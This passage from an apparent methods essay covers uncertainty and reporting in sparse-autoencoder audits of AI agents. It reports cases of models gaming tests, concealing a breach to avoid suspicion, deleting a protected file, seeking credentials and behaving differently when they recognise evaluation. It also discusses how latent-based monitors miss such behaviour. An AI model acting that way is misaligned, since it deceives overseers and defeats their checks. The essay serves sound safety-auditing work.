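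Removing latents in groups has its own risks. Removing the same kind of family barely changed the model's estimate of the neutrino's direction with three of the seeds, but changed it by about 10 degrees with the fourth. The fourth seed's family included a latent that the SAE needed to reconstruct activations in general. An outlying result may therefore come from a mistake in choosing the latents, which is worth checking for before computing a variance.

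*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* made a similar comparison for thousands of pairs of latents in two image models. It counted a pair as agreeing if the two ablations' effects on the model's output differed by at most half the size of the first effect. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs agreed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, and no pairs agreed when the matches were shuffled. The intervals around these percentages treat the trained SAEs as fixed, so they don't measure how much the percentages would change with new seeds.

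The study also found a way to predict which pairs would agree without running the later layers. Comparing what the two latents add to the activation gave the wrong prediction for fewer than 2% of pairs. The audit team could use this to find poor matches, but it shouldn't just drop them. Dropping the effect of 0.22 would raise the average to 0.395 and cut the variance between dictionaries by a third, even though the team would have learned nothing new about the agent.

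### Ruling out explanations with history matching

Having a mean and a variance, the team can ask which explanations of the agent's behaviour are still possible. Statisticians do this for simulators with history matching, which discards parameter values that cannot be reconciled with the observations instead of looking for the best ones. Iskauskas, Vernon and colleagues (2022), in *Emulation and History Matching using the hmer Package*, define the implausibility of a parameter value $x$ as

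$$I(x) = \frac{\left|\,\text{E}[f(x)] - z\,\right|}{\sqrt{\text{Var}_{\text{emulator}} + \text{Var}_{\text{observation}} + \text{Var}_{\text{discrepancy}}}}$$

The numerator is the distance between the emulator's prediction and the observation $z$. The denominator is the standard deviation this distance should have, given all the known sources of error.

Researchers usually discard values with an implausibility above 3. This threshold comes from a theorem by Friedrich Pukelsheim, which implies that any continuous distribution with a single peak has at least 95% of its probability within three standard deviations of the mean. Two standard deviations are enough for a normal distribution, but the distribution here is partly a matter of judgement, so its shape is unknown.

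Bower, Vernon and colleagues (2010), in *The Parameter Space of Galaxy Formation*, applied this to a simulator of how galaxies form, with 16 uncertain parameters. They built emulators for the numbers of galaxies of different brightness, discarded implausible parameter values, ran the simulator again in the remaining region and repeated the process. After four rounds, 0.26% of the original space was left. Even so, the published version of the simulator was one of many acceptable choices, and among the runs that matched the observations well, four of the ten most influential parameters still took values across their entire original ranges.

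History matching suits SAEs because several explanations can fit equally well, and a search for the best fit would return only one of them. In *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching*, Iskauskas, Knobbe and colleagues (2026) point out that common calibration methods return an answer even when no parameter values fit acceptably. History matching can instead rule out every candidate, and the audit team would then know that its list lacks the right explanation or that its stated uncertainties are too small. They also stress that low implausibility does not imply a good fit, because it can also result from large uncertainty.

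In the audit, the observed effect is 0.36 and the total standard deviation is 0.1525. The explanation that the agent doesn't use the concept at all predicts an effect of zero:

$$I(0) = \frac{0.36}{0.1525} \approx 2.4$$

This is below 3, so the team can't rule out an effect of zero. The range of 0.06 to 0.66 excludes zero only because it uses two standard deviations instead of three. An effect of 0.9, the average drop in the original spliced-model experiment, has an implausibility of 3.5, so the team can rule it out, along with every other effect above 0.82.

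An explanation usually makes several predictions, and the simplest rule is to judge it by its worst failure. But a true explanation that makes many predictions may fail one through bad luck or a faulty measurement. Bower and colleagues guarded against this in their early rounds by ignoring each parameter setting's highest implausibility and applying stricter cutoffs, of 2.7 and 2.3, to the second and third highest.

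### Whether to divide by the number of dictionaries

If the team divided the variance between dictionaries by five, as people usually do when averaging measurements, that variance would fall from 0.0124 to 0.0025 and the total standard deviation would fall to 0.116. The implausibility of zero would then be 3.1, and the team could report that the agent does use the concept, so the verdict depends on whether they divide.

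Suppose dictionary $i$ gives the effect

$$y_i = \theta + b + e_i$$

where $\theta$ is the true effect of the network's own representation, $b$ is an error that all the dictionaries share and $e_i$ is an error particular to one of them. Averaging five dictionaries reduces the variance of the individual errors to a fifth but leaves $b$ untouched. The spread between dictionaries reveals nothing about $b$ either, because it moves all the effects equally.

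Dividing is right if $b$ is negligible or if the external term already covers it. All five effects are positive, which strengthens the case for dividing. If each effect were equally likely to be positive or negative, all five would be positive only one time in 32.

Goldstein and colleagues do not divide, because they regard each perturbed run as a version of the simulator that might be as close to reality as any other. More runs then describe the spread better but don't make it smaller. On this view, the network's true effect is like one more draw from the same distribution as the five. (Strictly, one should then add another fifth of the variance, since the average is itself uncertain, which lowers the implausibility of zero to 2.2.)

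In the audit, leaving the variance undivided adds 0.0099 to the total as an extra allowance for shared error. Not dividing is the safer default when a team doesn't know how large $b$ is, but it may count some errors twice if the external term also covers them. A team that divides the variance should put its whole allowance for $b$ in the external term, where readers can see it.

There is reason to expect $b$ to be substantial. If all the SAEs spread concealment over several latents or leave part of it in the reconstruction error, ablating one latent in each will understate the effect of concealment. The team can therefore guess that the true effect is larger than 0.36, but not how much larger.

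### Errors that move together

Adding variances also assumes that the errors are uncorrelated. If errors from the choice of dictionary and external errors had a correlation of 0.5, the total standard deviation in the audit would rise from 0.15 to 0.19 and the implausibility of zero would fall to 1.9. In *The use of multiple models within an organisation*, Dent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) describe a simple way to pass uncertainty through a chain of models, and warn that this method treats the models' discrepancies as independent. They recommend drawing a diagram of which uncertain quantities affect which others. For the audit, the diagram would show that a wrong label affects the latent's match in every dictionary.

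Related errors can also help correct a forecast. In the predator example, when a run overestimated the first population peak, its error at the second peak tended to be predictable. Goldstein and colleagues used the known error at the first peak to correct the forecast of the second, which made the forecast more accurate and narrowed its range.

The audit team can benefit in the same way when it compares two effects. It had worried that the latent might push the agent towards "No" regardless of the truth. This predicts the same effect on the 20 other transcripts where the latent was active as on the denials. Suppose the five dictionaries give these results:

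| Dictionary | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the denials | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Effect on the other transcripts | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.19 | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| Difference | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

A dictionary that gives a large effect on one group also gives a large effect on the other, so the difference between the two effects hardly varies across dictionaries. It averages 0.294, with a variance of 0.0005. The team adds a sampling variance of 0.0027 and a judged variance of 0.0025 for external error, which is small because an error that shifts both effects equally cancels out. The implausibility of "no difference" is then 3.9, which is high enough to rule it out. If the team had treated the errors in the two effects as independent, with the full external variance for each, the implausibility would have been 1.4, which is too low to rule it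 out.

### Who sets the external term

Leaving out the external variance would set it to exactly zero, which is also a judgement and is much harder to defend than 0.01, even though 0.01 looks arbitrary. Bower and colleagues note that ignoring discrepancy makes every later conclusion conditional on the simulator being perfect. Dent and colleagues suggest that even a rough allowance, such as an extra 10% of error, is much better than none.

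This reply shows that the number should be above zero, but it doesn't justify 0.01. It would also help to state the value at which the verdict would change. With the variance between dictionaries undivided, the team could rule out zero only if the external standard deviation were below 0.034. Readers who are sure the external error is larger than this will agree with the team's verdict, even if they disagree about the exact figure.

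Experts can also give reasons for their number. mogp-emulator's *Discussion* page on expert assessment recommends listing the simulator's known defects, separating them into parts that are as independent as possible, and estimating how much the output would change if someone fixed each one. Experts who are reluctant to commit themselves can give ranges. The audit team's list might look like this, with invented values:

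| Known defect | Judged standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Part of the concept lies outside the ablated latents | 0.07 |
| Backup pathways compensate for the ablation | 0.05 |
| Real users' transcripts differ from the test transcripts | 0.05 |

The squares add up to 0.0099, or about 0.01. A reader who thinks backup pathways are a bigger problem can change that row and redo the sum. The team can also replace a row with a measurement, for instance by repeating the ablation on deployment transcripts. This would turn part of the external discrepancy into internal discrepancy.

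Bower and colleagues instead generated imaginary galaxy counts at various distances from the real ones and had an expert decide, for each, whether a simulator that produced it should be rejected. The answers suggested accepting counts within a band about a factor of two wide, and the uncertainty set by this judgment came to dominate the total. They deliberately chose a cautious value and noted that the effect of a smaller one could be tested later.

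They were also judging a simulator that some of them had helped to build. Their allowance left its published version just inside the acceptable region, which reassured them but might reassure a sceptic less. In the audit, a large external term helps a developer who wants to say that the agent doesn't use concealment, because zero remains a plausible effect, while a small term helps a developer who claims that the effect is too small to matter. No choice is cautious for every claim, so someone without a stake in the result should set the term before seeing the ablation effects. Dent and colleagues recommend recording the reasons for each judgement, so that people can later compare the judgement with what happened.

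With enough data, statisticians can estimate the discrepancy instead. mogp-emulator's *Discussion* page on formal assessment describes how, but says that the 11 observations in the galaxy study would give an imprecise estimate unless the experts already had reliable information.

SAE researchers could create such data by training known behaviours into a network, so that they know roughly what removing each concept should do. They could then run the whole procedure on each behaviour and measure how far its estimates fall from the known effects. Twelve such cases would narrow the standard deviation of the error only to between about 0.7 and 1.7 times its estimated value, again assuming a normal distribution. These trained-in behaviours may also be easier for an SAE to capture than ones that arise in ordinary training, so part of the external term would still depend on judgement.

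## Reporting findings that bear on safety

The audit team now has to write up its result for the people who will decide whether to release the agent. OpenAI and Anthropic have published safety findings that rely on SAE latents. Experiments on the networks themselves support the positive findings fairly well, but there is much less evidence for the claims that something was absent.

### OpenAI's "toxic persona" latent

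Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million latents. They picked the 1,000 latents whose average activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. The strongest of the ten was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

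The latent also detected jailbreaks that give the model a lawless character, separating them from ordinary prompts with an AUC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports persona latents in four other models that could also be used to steer misalignment in both directions, so the finding doesn't depend on one network or one dictionary.

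Wang and colleagues trained the SAE on GPT-4o before its chat training and then applied it to chat versions. Their appendix on the SAE's training lists the settings but doesn't report a reconstruction error. The steering result doesn't need one, but two other claims need more numbers.

The latent could give early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. But a model fine-tuned on 5% bad data isn't an early stage of one fine-tuned on 75%, and if it is harmless, the warning is a false alarm. A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests gives the idea some support, because it also scored 0% and had raised activation, and other tests showed that it had become more deceptive. A developer would still need to know the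 false-alarm rate over many ordinary fine-tuning runs.

The search can also miss relevant latents. When Wang and colleagues ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without prompts chosen to reveal misalignment, the four main persona latents ranked between 45th and 73rd, and two of the ten fell outside the top 1,000. The original search considered only latents that had become more active. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined latents that had become less active and found several that support good behaviour. Neither search would find a latent that was equally active before and after fine-tuning, because the method begins by selecting the latents that differ most between the two models (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*).

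### Test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Anthropic tried to measure this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by comparing an early version of the model with the final one on scenarios designed to elicit misconduct. The *System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, lists latents for fake or fictional content among those whose activity rose most between the two versions.

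Anthropic then steered the final model away from such directions. In 100 scenarios where the unmodified model never misbehaved, steering away from the most effective direction raised the rate of misconduct to 8–9%. Steering with ten random latents at the same strength produced no misconduct. Four of the 14 directions tested came from pairs of contrasting prompts instead of the SAE, and steering away from one of these made the model delete incriminating files that it otherwise left alone.

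A result of 9 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 16%, and the measured effect of the best of 14 directions is likely to be an overestimate. The effect was smaller in scenarios about research sabotage and absent in those about financial crime. Without steering, the latents' activity only weakly predicted which transcripts would contain misconduct. Steering along these directions can therefore change the model's behaviour, but the directions seem to explain little of its ordinary variation.

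Anthropic checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable between versions of the model, but gave no figures. It also reported that its analysis of changing latents found none related to deception or secrecy, but called these experiments "far from airtight". One weakness is that ranking latents by change would miss a deception latent that was equally active at the start and end. Another is that the published lists contain only ten latents per dataset, and a list that short would have missed all four of OpenAI's main persona latents in the search on fine-tuning data.

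### Two readings of an inactive latent in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview uses latents to interpret single episodes. In one, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a query that was too broad, saw the answer and submitted it, widening the confidence interval to avoid suspicion. No concerning latents were active while it wrote the query, which Anthropic took as a sign that the breach was accidental. Latents for cheating became active once the answer appeared.

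In one episode, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. Anthropic examined the episode with an SAE and an activation verbaliser, a language model trained to describe activations in words. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned someone grading the work on about 10% of the tokens. The SAE showed latents for rule-breaking but none for graders. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned a latent for graders.

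Anthropic treated inactive latents as evidence about the model in the first episode and as a fault in the SAE in the second. Both readings may be right. The cheating latents became active later in the first transcript, so they could respond in that setting, whereas no grader latent became active at any point in the second. But neither episode shows how often such latents stay inactive during deliberate cheating. The verbaliser is not reliable enough to establish this either, since Anthropic warns that its output sometimes contains invented details.

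The same card shows why reports of steering results should state the steering strength. In an episode where the model searched for login credentials, steering towards a latent for unsafe code reduced the searching because the model refused to continue. Steering away from the latent also reduced it, because the model never considered searching. In some other settings, moderate steering towards such latents increased misconduct, while stronger steering reduced it.

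### Searches where the answer is known

Researchers can measure what a search misses by hiding something for it to find, as Anthropic did in an experiment led by Sam Marks. According to Wang and colleagues, some of the teams in that experiment used SAEs to find a problem behaviour they hadn't known about and trace it to training data. This is better evidence for auditing than Wang and colleagues' own study at OpenAI, where, as they acknowledge, the researchers knew the behaviour from the start. But a few successful teams are not enough to estimate a detection rate precisely.

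*AuditBench* (2026) extends the idea to a collection of models with hidden behaviours. Its SAE tool runs a model on 50 prompts and keeps the 50 strongest latents at each token. A language model then discards latents that look merely syntactic, along with tokens whose latents don't form a coherent group. The company Goodfire built the SAE for the original Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, not for the altered models. Each step could lose the latent that matters. If the SAE had learned 80% of the relevant features, the prompts activated 70% of those, and the filters kept 60% of the activated ones, the search would find 34% of the relevant features. Testing on models whose hidden behaviours are known measures this overall rate directly.

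### How much "we found nothing" can establish

A positive finding can hold even if the SAE is poor. If steering with one direction changes the network's behaviour and steering with random directions doesn't, the other features the SAE missed hardly matter. But a claim that something is absent could be wrong because of anything the search missed, so it needs an estimate of the latent's recall, which is the share of real cases in which the latent activates.

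Suppose a share $p$ of transcripts contain the behaviour and the latent catches a share $r$ of those. The chance of catching nothing in $n$ independent transcripts is $(1 - rp)^n$. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{r} \approx \frac{3}{rn}$$

With 3,000 transcripts and no activations, the bounds are:

| Recall | Upper bound on the rate | Possible cases per million transcripts |
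|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 80% | 0.125% | 1,250 |
| 40% | 0.25% | 2,500 |
| 10% | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| Unknown | None | Any number |

If recall is unknown, it could be zero, and the latent would then stay inactive however often the behaviour occurred. Even measured recall is uncertain. If the latent activated on 40 of 100 known cases, its true recall could be as low as 30%. Accounting for this uncertainty by splitting the permitted 5% error equally between recall and the rate raises the bound from 0.25% to 0.41%.

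In practice, latents also give false alarms. The audit's latent was active on 4.4% of transcripts without a denial, so 3,000 such transcripts would produce about 130 alarms. The formula then applies to the cases that reviewers confirm, provided they recognise every real case. If they recognise only half of the real cases, the effective recall is halved. Raising the threshold until the alarms stop makes the result look cleaner but also lowers recall.

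Very rare misconduct may not appear in the sample. Anthropic tested whether models could deliberately act this rarely by asking them to take a harmless action 1% of the time. Mythos Preview took the action in 2 of 4,000 samples (0.05%) when the prompt contained a random string, and never when it had no source of randomness. If an agent misbehaved at a rate of 0.05%, a sample of 3,000 transcripts would have a 22% chance of containing no misconduct for a latent to detect.

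### When to measure again

An SAE's error figures apply only to the version of the network and the range of inputs on which they were measured. Wang and colleagues expected their SAE to keep working after fine-tuning because the fine-tuning was brief. They suggest that longer training may require crosscoders, which learn a shared set of latents from several models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* notes that its method, which uses a fixed SAE, shows only which existing latents became stronger or weaker. A fixed SAE can therefore miss a feature that formed during fine-tuning.

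As with the rare features discussed earlier, the FVU may hardly change. If the new feature's direction adds 2% to the total variance and the SAE misses it entirely, an FVU of 0.20 rises only to 0.216.

A latent's effects can also change while its reconstruction error stays the same. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual latents in Mythos Preview often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It analysed the internals of early versions of the model and cautions that the behaviours it observed may not represent those of the final version. Reports of ablation results therefore need to state which version of the model was tested.

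New inputs can raise the error without any change to the weights, as Russian text did for one of the SAEs discussed earlier. A reasonable schedule would be:

| Event | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| Any change to the weights | FVU, recall on stored test cases, and the main ablation |
| New tools, instructions, languages or users | FVU and recall on transcripts from the new setting |
| No known change | FVU on a regular sample of logs |
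| A confirmed case that the latent missed | Recall and the label, with any absence claim suspended |

The team should decide in advance how large a change would trigger a full repeat. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away each small deterioration.

### A one-page report

Barez and colleagues describe recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. A short form can help with both by recording what another team would need to repeat the work and what result would count against the claim. The example below uses the audit's earlier figures and new invented ones for the controls and the deployment sample.

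| Entry | The audit's report |
|---|---|
| Claim | Removing the latent's contribution lowers the log-odds of "No" more when the agent denies a planted fault than in other transcripts where the latent is active. |
| Model and SAE | Agent version 3.1, one layer, five SAEs that differ in seed and settings |
| Inputs | 500 test transcripts, 1,000 further denials, and 3,000 deployment transcripts in which a user asked whether anything had gone wrong |
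| Reconstruction | Content FVU of 0.35 on the test transcripts and 0.40 on the denials |
| Behaviour after splicing | Same answer as the original in 41 of 50 denials |
| Label | "Denying a fault"; active on 400 of 500 lies and 290 of 500 oversights |
| Controls | Removing latents of similar strength lowered the log-odds by 0.02. The team did not test a network with random weights. |
| Combined range | The difference is 0.29, with a range of 0.14 to 0.45. The effect on denials is 0.36, with a range of 0.06 to 0.66. Both ranges extend two standard deviations either side and include judged allowances for error. At the stricter threshold of three standard deviations, the team can rule out zero for the difference but not for the effect on denials. |
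| Absence | Reviewers checked 130 alarms from the deployment transcripts and confirmed no lies. The rate of lies is at most 0.16% if the latent catches lies in deployment as often as in tests. Otherwise there is no bound. |
| Untested assumptions | Real lies resemble the test cases, reviewers recognise every lie, and no other layer compensates for the ablation. |
| Decision it can support | Choosing transcripts for human review. It can't support releasing the agent without other checks on its honesty. |
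| Valid until | The weights, tools or instructions change |

The "Decision" entry matters most, because its readers may not know what an FVU of 0.40 implies. Before seeing the results, the team should write this entry and decide which figures would be good enough. The team should also keep the entry on untested controls, since readers would otherwise assume the team had run them.

### Choosing the words

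The same results can support very different sentences:

| Not warranted | Warranted |
|---|---|
| "The agent knows it is lying." | "A latent that is active on most lies and many honest oversights was active just before the answer." |
| "We found the mechanism behind the agent's denials." | "Removing one latent's contribution lowered the odds of 'No' by about 30%, with a range of 6% to 48% at two standard deviations. At three, we can't rule out no effect." |
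| "The agent does not lie to users." | "Reviewers confirmed no lies among 130 alarms from 3,000 transcripts. The latent catches 80% of lies in our tests, and its recall in deployment is unknown." |

Words for mental states need particular care. In its summary for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive". Many readers will take "aware" to mean that the model judged the actions to be wrong. But a latent for rule-breaking might be active only because the action involves breaking a rule, as it would be when the model reads about someone else breaking one. Anthropic made this distinction in its account of Mythos Preview's search for credentials, where it found signs that the model represented the actions as unsafe but no clear evidence that the model knew they were wrong. A narrower wording for Mythos 5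 would be that latents associated with rule-breaking were active during the actions.

### Objections to reporting these figures

A finding confirmed by steering needs no measure of how faithful the SAE is. OpenAI's researchers added a direction to GPT-4o's own activations, so the SAE's reconstruction error never entered the network, and the malicious answers are evidence however large that error is. But the experiment shows only what happens when someone adds that direction. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering with certain latents changed the model's conduct, although the same latents only weakly predicted that conduct in ordinary transcripts. Behavioural tests also can't confirm that a search found everything.

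The work required is a stronger objection to some entries than to others. Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on 136 billion tokens, and training four more like it to check one latent would be hard to justify for an exploratory study. Smaller SAEs could be used with less compute, though they might not contain the latent. Most of the other figures take little work to report. Anthropic had already checked reconstruction error and sparsity across versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it could have published the numbers in one more line.

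The worry that these figures are falsely precise is harder to answer. The audit's range of 0.06 to 0.66 depends partly on allowances set by judgment, and its bound of 0.16% depends on lies in deployment resembling those in the tests. Someone who copies either figure into a summary may drop these conditions. Leaving the numbers out doesn't solve this, because readers of "we found no evidence of lying" will assume their own bound, probably close to zero. It helps to round the figures, mark those that rest on judgment, and state each condition in the same sentence as its number. If the team has no basis for estimating recall in deployment, reporting "no bound" is more useful than guessing.

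### Matching the evidence to the decision

How much of the form a team needs to fill in depends on what happens if the finding is wrong and whether anything else would catch the mistake. For exploratory work, the latent and some examples are enough. For a monitor that sends transcripts to human reviewers, the team needs to report precision and recall on realistic cases. If the monitor performs badly, the reviewers waste time or miss some cases they would have missed without it.

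A developer who cites latents as a reason to release a model needs the whole form, and someone outside the team should check it. The other evidence matters too. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 used SAE features alongside other interpretability methods and many behavioural tests, so an error in the SAE would have left some support for its conclusions.

Replacing another safeguard with a latent requires the most evidence. Suppose a developer can tolerate a certain kind of lie in at most one of every 100,000 transcripts. With a recall of 80%, the team would need about 375,000 transcripts without a confirmed case to show that the rate is within this limit. At the audit's false-alarm rate, people would have to review nearly 17,000 alarms. Even then, the true rate could exceed the limit if real lies were harder to catch than the test cases. For harms this rare and serious, the developer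 should keep safeguards that would still work if the latent missed every case, such as requiring a person to approve the agent's most consequential actions.
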